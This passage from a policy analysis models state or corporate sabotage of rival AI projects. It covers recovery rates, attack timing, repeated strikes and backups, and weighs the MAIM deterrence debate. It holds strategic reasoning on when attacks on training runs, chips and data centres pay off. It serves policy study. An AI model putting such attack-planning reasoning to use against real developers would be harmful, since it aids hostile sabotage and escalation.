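If the contest instead ends 18 months later, a player that attacks gets 46 if the rival holds back and 45 if the rival also attacks. A player that holds back gets 50 if the rival holds back and 49 if the rival attacks. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so the dilemma is gone. With these numbers, holding back becomes the better choice when the contest ends more than about three and a half months after the attacks. If everything were vulnerable, that threshold would be about 14 months.

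The players in this example can attack on only one date. If they could choose the date, each might wait until the other had too little time to recover, and the dilemma would return near the end of the contest.

If the victim can recover from an attack, the attack also does little to discourage it from investing in its own strength. In Kanniainen's model without cyber weapons, each country spends 25% of the prize's value on arms. If one country can destroy 90% of the other's arms and war itself costs little, each spends only 8%, because the victim expects to lose most of what it buys and the attacker needs less to win. With the remaining damage from the example, his formula gives 24.4% if the contest ends at once and almost exactly 25% if it ends after 18 months.

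### A prize that pays out over time

So far we have assumed that the winner takes everything on one date. But when two companies compete for customers, each earns something every month, depending on how strong it is that month.

Suppose the damage fades at a rate λ a year, and the attacker discounts future income at a rate *r* a year. The extra income from permanent damage is worth 1/*r* times its first year's rate. If the damage fades, the extra income is worth 1/(*r* + λ). Dividing the second by the first gives

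value of fading damage ÷ value of permanent damage = *r* ÷ (*r* + λ)

If the damage has a half-life of six months, it decays at a rate of λ = ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, this fading damage is worth 0.10 ÷ 1.49, or about 7%, of permanent damage.

In money, suppose the two companies share a market worth $10 billion a year. Destroying 27% of the rival's strength raises the attacker's share from 50% to 58%. If the damage is permanent, the extra income is worth about $7.8 billion today. If it fades with a half-life of six months, it is worth about $490 million. (That is 6% of the permanent value, slightly less than the formula gives, because the formula is exact only for small amounts of damage.)

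Even a small amount of permanent damage accounts for most of an attack's value. If a fifth of the damage is permanent, the attack is worth about 25% as much as one whose damage is all permanent, and nearly four-fifths of that value comes from the permanent fifth. An attacker that wants market share should therefore care much more about driving away a rival's best staff than about the length of an outage.

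The discount rate is also uncertain. A company that thinks the next two years will decide everything might discount at 50% a year, which would make fading damage worth 27% as much as permanent damage.

#### One's own gains fade too

The comparison so far is unfair to sabotage, because rivals copy what a developer achieves, so the gains from effort don't last for ever either. If one's own lead fades at a rate δ, the same reasoning gives

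value of sabotage ÷ value of effort = (*r* + δ) ÷ (*r* + λ)

for attacks and improvements that change the ratio of strengths by the same small percentage. The table uses a discount rate of 10%. A number above 1 means that sabotage is worth more.

| Half-life of own lead | Rival repairs half in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 29 |
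| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 12 months | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| Never fades | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If rivals copy an attacker's advances as fast as they repair the damage from sabotage, the discount rate doesn't affect the comparison, and sabotage is worth exactly as much as effort. The 7% figure is therefore right only for an attacker whose gains are permanent. This could be true of a company with a method nobody else can work out, but probably not of one whose rivals are a few months behind and read everything it publishes.

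The advantage from extra chips shrinks as quickly as the loss from destroyed ones. If a developer adds 10% to its compute ahead of schedule and compute then quadruples each year, the addition is worth only 2.5% of its compute a year later. Destroying 10% of a rival's chips likewise leaves the rival 2.5% short a year later. For hardware, the choice therefore depends mostly on whether buying chips or destroying them is cheaper, and destroying them may well be cheaper if one ignores how the victim responds.

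Effort has another advantage over sabotage that the formula leaves out. A better model is still useful and earns money after everyone else has one like it, whereas a rival's ruined training run is of no use to anyone.

### When to attack

Recovery gives an attacker a reason to wait. In the example with 30% vulnerable, if the contest is certain to end in 12 months, attacking today gives the attacker a 52% chance of winning, attacking in six months gives it 54%, and attacking on the last day gives it 58%.

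Waiting is risky if nobody knows when the contest will end. Suppose it ends in either month 3 or month 12, with equal probability. An attack today gives the attacker an average 53.5% chance of winning. An attack planned for month 6 gives 51.8%, because half the time the contest ends before the attack.

In the extreme case, the chance that the contest ends in the next month is the same however long it has already lasted. The expected time remaining never shrinks, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting. If the average wait is *m* years, the expected share of the damage that remains at the end is 1 ÷ (1 + λ*m*). With an average wait of one year, that share is 42%, compared with 25% if the contest were certain to last exactly a year. Uncertainty about the end date therefore makes an early attack more valuable, because the contest might end before the victim has recovered.

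Good intelligence about a rival's progress raises the return on sabotage. An attacker that can see a decisive training run coming can wait for it and do more damage for the same money. The players in Gürtler and Münster's model also wait until the final round to attack the leader, but they do so because they can then see who is ahead.

Attacks on chip factories are an exception, since they lose most of their effect if they come late.

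### Repeated attacks

An attacker can make up for recovery by attacking again. Suppose each attack destroys 90% of what the rival has rebuilt within its vulnerable 30%, and, as before, the remaining damage halves every six months. After several rounds, the rival's position settles into a regular cycle. The table gives averages over that cycle, which matter if the contest could end at any time.

| Time between attacks | Average damage to rival's total strength | Attacker's average chance |
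|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15% | 54% |
| 6 months | 20% | 56% |
| 3 months | 25% | 57% |
| 1 month | 28% | 58% |

Repeated attacks make temporary damage nearly permanent, but the returns fall quickly. Going from one attack a year to two raises the attacker's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, while going from four to twelve raises it by only 1.1. The chance never exceeds 59%, however frequent the attacks, because they can't destroy 70% of the rival's strength.

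Each attack may also be harder or riskier than the last. Kanniainen notes that using a cyber weapon reveals information to the target, which may be able to reverse-engineer it. The target can then fix the weakness the weapon exploited and perhaps use the weapon against the attacker. His formal model includes neither possibility. A modeller who assumes that difficulty and risk stay constant will probably overestimate how many attacks are worth making.

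A victim that recovers can also retaliate. In the laboratory experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, players retaliated when someone sabotaged them, and the threat of this deterred sabotage as long as the victim could tell who was responsible. If retaliation does equal damage, the ratio of strengths returns to its earlier value, so each side has the same chance of winning as before, though both are weaker and have spent resources on their attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly describes mutual deterrence by sabotage as a slowdown on both sides.

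### Spending on backups

A developer that expects an attack can reduce its vulnerable share, for example by spreading its work over more sites, or shorten the half-life of the damage, for example by reserving spare chips and practising a restart. Halving the half-life multiplies the remaining damage by 2<sup>−*T*/*h*</sup>, so it helps more than halving the vulnerable share, which halves the remaining damage, if the contest ends more than one original half-life after the attack.

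| Time from attack to end of contest | Damage with no preparation | With half the vulnerable share | With half the half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | 10% | 14% |
| 6 months | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| 12 months | 7% | 3% | 2% |

A developer should therefore make itself harder to hit before a deadline, but put more of its money into recovering quickly in a longer race. Faster recovery also helps against attacks nobody predicted, whereas spreading out the sites helps only if the attacker targets sites.

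Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the chance of an attack is 20%, and the contest would end six months after the attack. Halving the half-life raises the victim's chance of winning after an attack from 46.4% to 48.3%, which should be worth up to about $370 million to the developer. Duplicating a frontier data centre costs much more than that, so on these numbers it would make sense to have tested backups and some reserved capacity but not a complete second site.

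Preparation also makes an attack less likely by lowering the attacker's return, though this may come partly at the expense of other targets. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI for cybersecurity, and argues that defenders spend too much on private protection, which partly redirects attackers to other victims, and too little on sharing information about threats. Faster recovery could redirect attacks in the same way among half a dozen companies, but not in a race between two states, where the attacker has no other rival to target.

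### The cost of a month of delay

A planner might prefer to compare the cost of delaying a rival by a month directly with the cost of getting a month ahead. The result depends on when the delay and the lead are measured.

Suppose an attack costs $1 billion and delays a rival by four months, but the rival makes up three of those months by the time the contest ends a year later. The attack costs $250 million per month of initial delay and $1 billion per month of delay that remains at the end. The attacker could instead have spent $1.5 billion on its own project and gained a three-month lead, half of which its rivals would have erased by copying within the year. That lead would cost $500 million per month at first and $1 billion per month at the end. Sabotage therefore costs half as much per month at first, but the two options are equally good value by the end of the contest.

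The size of the correction depends on whether the attack also stops research. For the six-week stop calculated earlier, the cost per remaining day roughly quadruples within a year if research continues, but rises by less than half if research stops too. An attacker that compares only the lengths of the two outages will miss most of the difference between them.

The money spent on the attack may be the smallest part of its cost. The attacker also risks sanctions, retaliation or war, and these risks don't fade as the victim recovers. If their expected cost is $3 billion, the attack in this example costs $4 billion per remaining month, and the attacker clearly does better by improving its own project.

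Models of sabotage assume that somebody always gets the prize, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, so they don't apply directly to an attacker that doesn't want anyone to win soon. A state that wants more time before superintelligence exists, as MAIM's supporters do, cares about when the first developer succeeds. Delaying the leader by four months gives that state four more months only if no other developer succeeds in the meantime.

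### Which numbers have evidence behind them

Nobody has estimated this model with data from AI developers. Some of its inputs have evidence behind them, and others are guesses.

| Input | Evidence | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable share | Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 | Fair for an attack on one run. The 30% used here is a guess |
| Fraction destroyed | A few drone strikes and cyberattacks. Yandex says its supercomputers survived | Poor. 90% is probably too high for most attacks |
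| Half-life | Growth of compute, simplified models, recovery of cloud services | Fair for hardware if new chips keep arriving, poor otherwise |
| Time to the end of the contest | Forecasts of AI progress | Poor, and recent forecasts have missed badly |
| Fading of one's own lead | Gaps of a few months between leading companies, and up to a year for small open models | Suggestive. A gap between companies isn't the same thing as a half-life |
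| Discount rate | None specific to AI | A guess |
| Contest formula | Mathematical convenience, and some support for its general direction | Untested for AI |

Contest models predict that people sabotage more when the reward for winning rises or the penalty for sabotage falls. The supporting evidence comes mostly from sport and laboratory experiments. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three, players committed more fouls. Amegashie describes a study of 1,422 judo fights at two world championships, which found considerably more minor offences after a 2009 rule change let fighters commit one without a penalty. These findings don't establish whether a developer twice as strong as its rival wins two-thirds of the time or nearly always.

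The half-life and the time to the end of the contest matter most, because they appear in the exponent. If the contest ends after 6 months instead of 18, and the half-life is 12 months instead of 6, the remaining damage is 19% instead of 3%. Both assumptions are plausible. The vulnerable share would have to be more than five times as large to produce the same change, which is impossible when it starts at 30%.

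## Can a threat that only delays a rival still deter it?

In contest models, the value of sabotage depends on the damage it does. MAIM's supporters hope the threat alone will persuade states not to bid for dominance, so that nobody has to carry it out. But if a state can threaten only a few months' delay, an ambitious rival might accept the delay and carry on.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means convincing a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment means convincing it that the consequences will outweigh the benefits even if the project succeeds. The MIRI essay's examples are arming an ally, which makes an invasion less likely to succeed, and threatening sanctions, which makes one more expensive. Sabotaging a training run is denial, but MAIM also includes punishment, since its last resort is wider hostilities against targets that may have nothing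 to do with AI.

A state that expects its rival to carry out the threat still gains from its project if

chance of winning × value of the prize > cost of the project + cost of the punishment

Suppose two equally strong states compete for a prize worth 20 times what each spends on its project. The table applies the basic contest formula to some of the earlier attacks. The last column shows how much punishment, in multiples of the project's cost, would have to accompany each attack to make the project not worth pursuing.

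| Threatened attack | Victim's chance of winning | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 9 |
| Destroys 90% of the victim's strength for good | 9% | 0.8 |
| Destroys 90%, but the damage halves every six months and the contest lasts another 18 months | 47% | 8.4 |
| The same, but only 30% of the victim's strength is vulnerable | 49% | 8.8 |

The threat of permanently destroying a rival's AI progress would almost be enough to deter it without further punishment. If the rival would have time to recover, the threat of attack reduces the punishment needed to deter it by less than a tenth. Surviving knowledge weakens a threat of denial because it lets the rival try again, but it doesn't make sanctions or a blockade less harmful.

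In this example, denial alone would deter the victim only if it cut the victim's chance of winning below 5%. The threat has to make failure more certain as the prize grows, and MAIM's supporters think the prize is world dominance. The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by giving up. Deterring a state that expects a rival to dominate it if it gives up will take an even stronger threat. On the other hand, the MIRI essay points out that leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them from a gamble that looks good on average.

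Strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. The MIRI essay's main concern is therefore that if sabotage can't deny a rival its goal, a state that relies on MAIM will have to threaten punishment, which is more dangerous.

### The dispute over MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang based MAIM on the claim that AI projects are easy to disable and hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that security at most companies is lax, and that protecting everything would take time and money away from research.

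These are good reasons to think a capable state could disrupt a project. They are much weaker evidence about how long the disruption would last, because they concern hardware and access, and most of the victim's knowledge is elsewhere. The MIRI essay notes that even Stuxnet, a successful attack, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran went on enriching uranium for years afterwards.

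Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable and argue that MAIM lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond to each point.

| What made nuclear deterrence stable | Wildeford and Delaney on AI sabotage | Hendrycks and Khoja's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A rival can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and an ambiguous threat can also deter |
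| Everyone can see an attack coming | A state may hide its AI development or its significance | Transparency measures can make projects easier to observe |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
| The victim can still retaliate | Nobody knows whether it could | MAIM acts before the rival succeeds and doesn't rely on retaliation |
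| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Attacks may fail, and the victim can rebuild or move | MAIM is useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence |
| The weapons stay under control | Advanced AI may not | This is another reason to stop a rival's project |
| Both sides understand the situation | They don't yet | Norms change once states see the danger |

The answers on retaliation and attribution are convincing, because a state that sabotages a project to stop it doesn't need a surviving arsenal. The answer on reliability is partly a concession. A nuclear threat deters because the damage would be unbearable and nearly certain, while MAIM's supporters have to show that partial and temporary damage is enough.

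Proponents argue that a threat that only delays a rival can still deter it. They reason that a rival pursuing superintelligence regardless of the consequences would have to spend money on protection that it would otherwise have spent on research. If it also refused to negotiate or open its sites to inspection, it would reveal its intentions and give other states grounds for stronger measures. This is a reasonable case that threats would slow a determined rival, but stopping one would depend on the stronger measures.

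### Obeying can cost more than being attacked

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state that halts its AI programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack.

If knowledge survives, a rival may lose more by obeying a threat than by defying it. Suppose a state demands that its rival stop AI development for two years, and can carry out one attack that delays the rival by six months. A rival that obeys loses two years, while one that defies the demand loses six months and some equipment. The attacker would need four such attacks before the rival lost as much time by defying the demand as by obeying it. The attacker could also threaten punishment, but then most of the deterrence would come from the punishment rather than the delay.

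A threat of delay works better if both states have already agreed to stop. Suppose one of them secretly restarts, and the other finds out four months later and attacks. If the attack costs the cheat six months, it ends up two months worse off than if it had kept the agreement. The threat has to cancel only the head start, which is a much easier task than making a project fail for good. (The cheat would keep what it learned in those four months, so in practice the attack should cost it more than the head start.)

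Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to cooperation. They doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt development unless each could detect and stop violations. A delay may be enough to enforce such an agreement if both sides want it, but probably not to force it on a state that expects to win.

Enforcement also requires each side to notice cheating soon enough. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would mostly watch chips and data centres, and could miss better algorithms and new model designs. American policymakers said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although they had been following Chinese AI for years. States could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. A country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service might appear to be racing to superintelligence.

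The same problem makes it hard to judge whether an attack worked. Satellite pictures may show that a data centre is still in ruins, but not whether the victim's researchers have found a way to train the next model with half the chips. An attacker that can't see how much knowledge survived doesn't know how long it has delayed its rival.

### A 25% estimate

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument for MAIM into three steps and gives each a rough probability. For simplicity, it assumes that the United States leads and China makes the threats.

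1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks, and the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
3. If both of those happen, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, but small changes in them change the result a lot. It would be 15% if every step were 10 percentage points less likely, and 39% if every step were 10 points more likely.

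Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But by his own definition of a successful attack, that chance is 70% × 60%, or 42%, whether or not the United States backs down. The 17-point difference consists of cases in which China inflicts a long delay and the United States keeps racing. Those may be the most dangerous cases, because each side would have seen that the other was willing to take very large risks.

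A six-month delay would be hard to cause. In the earlier examples, the worst damage to a single training run caused a delay of less than three months, and the country's other developers would have carried on. Even a country that lost 90% of its chips in one strike was only four months behind after a year, provided new chips kept arriving. To delay the United States by six months, China would probably have to attack repeatedly or cut off the supply of chips. The 60% therefore seems high for anything short of open war, though Delaney's list of possible attacks goes as far as nuclear weapons.

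There are also reasons to doubt that a state would go that far. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a state may be deterred from threatening an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But they think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

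### What the time is worth

If a threat works, the rival stops for as long as it believes the threat, which could be years. If the threat fails and the state that made it attacks, that state gains only the delay the attack causes. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat will work, but a state that makes one also has to plan for it to fail.

#### Catching up

A delay can erase a rival's lead even if it can't stop the rival from eventually building superintelligence. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. An attack that delayed the United States by six months would then have let China catch up, if nothing delayed China too. MAIM's supporters mainly fear a monopoly on superintelligence, so they could reasonably count this as success.

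For the same reason, a defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model's weights as sabotage. The theft narrows the gap between the two states, and the victim can't undo it by restoring a backup. But the follower may still lack the chips to use what it stole. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete with the United States even with identical models, because it has less compute.

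Delaney also mentions sabotage that surviving copies don't undo. China could tamper with American models, or merely say that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use them in its armed forces, which would reduce the military advantage it had hoped to get from its lead.

Using the delay to catch up conflicts with its other uses, such as negotiating a settlement. Delaney expects that if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably escalate. China could make a settlement more likely by slowing its own projects too, but it would then give up the chance to overtake the United States.

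The opportunity may also exist for only one side. The researcher who built the 2026 strike model thinks a Chinese first strike on American computing would be almost infeasible. China would have to hit more targets with forces less able to reach them, and it would damage its own supply of imported chips. The United States could do more harm to China, but it has less need to because it is ahead.

#### Negotiating

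States could use the delay to build ways of checking compliance with an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres and devices that verify where chips are. Delaney thinks such checks largely determine whether a pause lasts, since each side will be tempted to cheat first if it can't tell whether the other is complying.

It probably matters whether the negotiations follow a threat or an attack. The strike modeller warns that a state forced to accept monitoring after an attack would be under intense pressure to evade it. The threat is also least persuasive early on, when it would be most useful, because an attack on chip supply has to come before a government has enough evidence to justify an act of war.

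For this reason the MIRI essay favours deterrence that sets red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to observe than an AI system's abilities, and a developer can't restore a missing chip factory from a backup.

#### Working on safety

Extra time may also help researchers learn to align superintelligence. To judge whether that time is worth a confrontation, Delaney compares a peaceful slowdown, a nuclear war and an American race without interference. The comparison depends on how bad the war would be, how likely alignment is with and without the extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be.

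A simple version counts war as being as bad as losing control of AI, and ignores which country leads afterwards. The confrontation is then worthwhile if

chance of war < 1 − (chance of alignment without the delay ÷ chance with it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of alignment is 70% without a delay and that each extra year adds 10 percentage points. A one-year delay would then justify a chance of war of up to 12.5%, but a two-month delay would justify only about 2.3%. An attack that the victim recovers from within weeks adds little time for safety research, while the risk of war may be almost as high as for one that causes a year's delay.

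The formula also assumes that researchers can use the whole delay. If a rival obeys a threat and stops training larger models, its safety researchers can still use their machines to study the models they have, but an attack that destroys the machines also stops much of that work.

### How the victim might respond

The attacked state's response could cancel the benefit of the delay. The strike modeller expects such a state to move its projects into hardened sites under military control and prioritize AI that can defeat the new threat. The attacker would then face a rival that was more hostile and harder to observe.

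A threat alone may have some of these effects. Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy, counterespionage and false reports that make their progress look slower than it is. Mazarr adds that the threat gives a state a reason to go faster, because it could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. Each side would also have to watch the other constantly for signs of a breakthrough, and he fears this would lead to wars over misread evidence.

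The two camps therefore give opposite advice on protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney lists further steps for anyone who prefers MAIM to a race, such as building data centres in remote places and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also relies on resilience.

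Mazarr argues his approach is closer to what kept the peace in the Cold War. Neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides remain vulnerable to a first strike, and peace depends on neither needing to launch one. The contest calculations give his view some support, since mutual attacks stopped being worthwhile once the victims had enough time to recover.

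But protection can also remove a rival's milder options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A state with good backups but poorly defended buildings would be in roughly this position, because its rival could achieve little by corrupting a training run and would have to destroy hardware to cause a long delay.

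Which advice is better depends partly on how quickly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one state complete control. In that case a few months' delay would rarely be decisive, and states could rely on recovery. He wrote early in 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. If AI begins to improve itself so fast that a few weeks could decide the race, even a developer with perfect backups might not recover in time. Rendall and colleagues think that is also when a rival would be most willing to risk a war.
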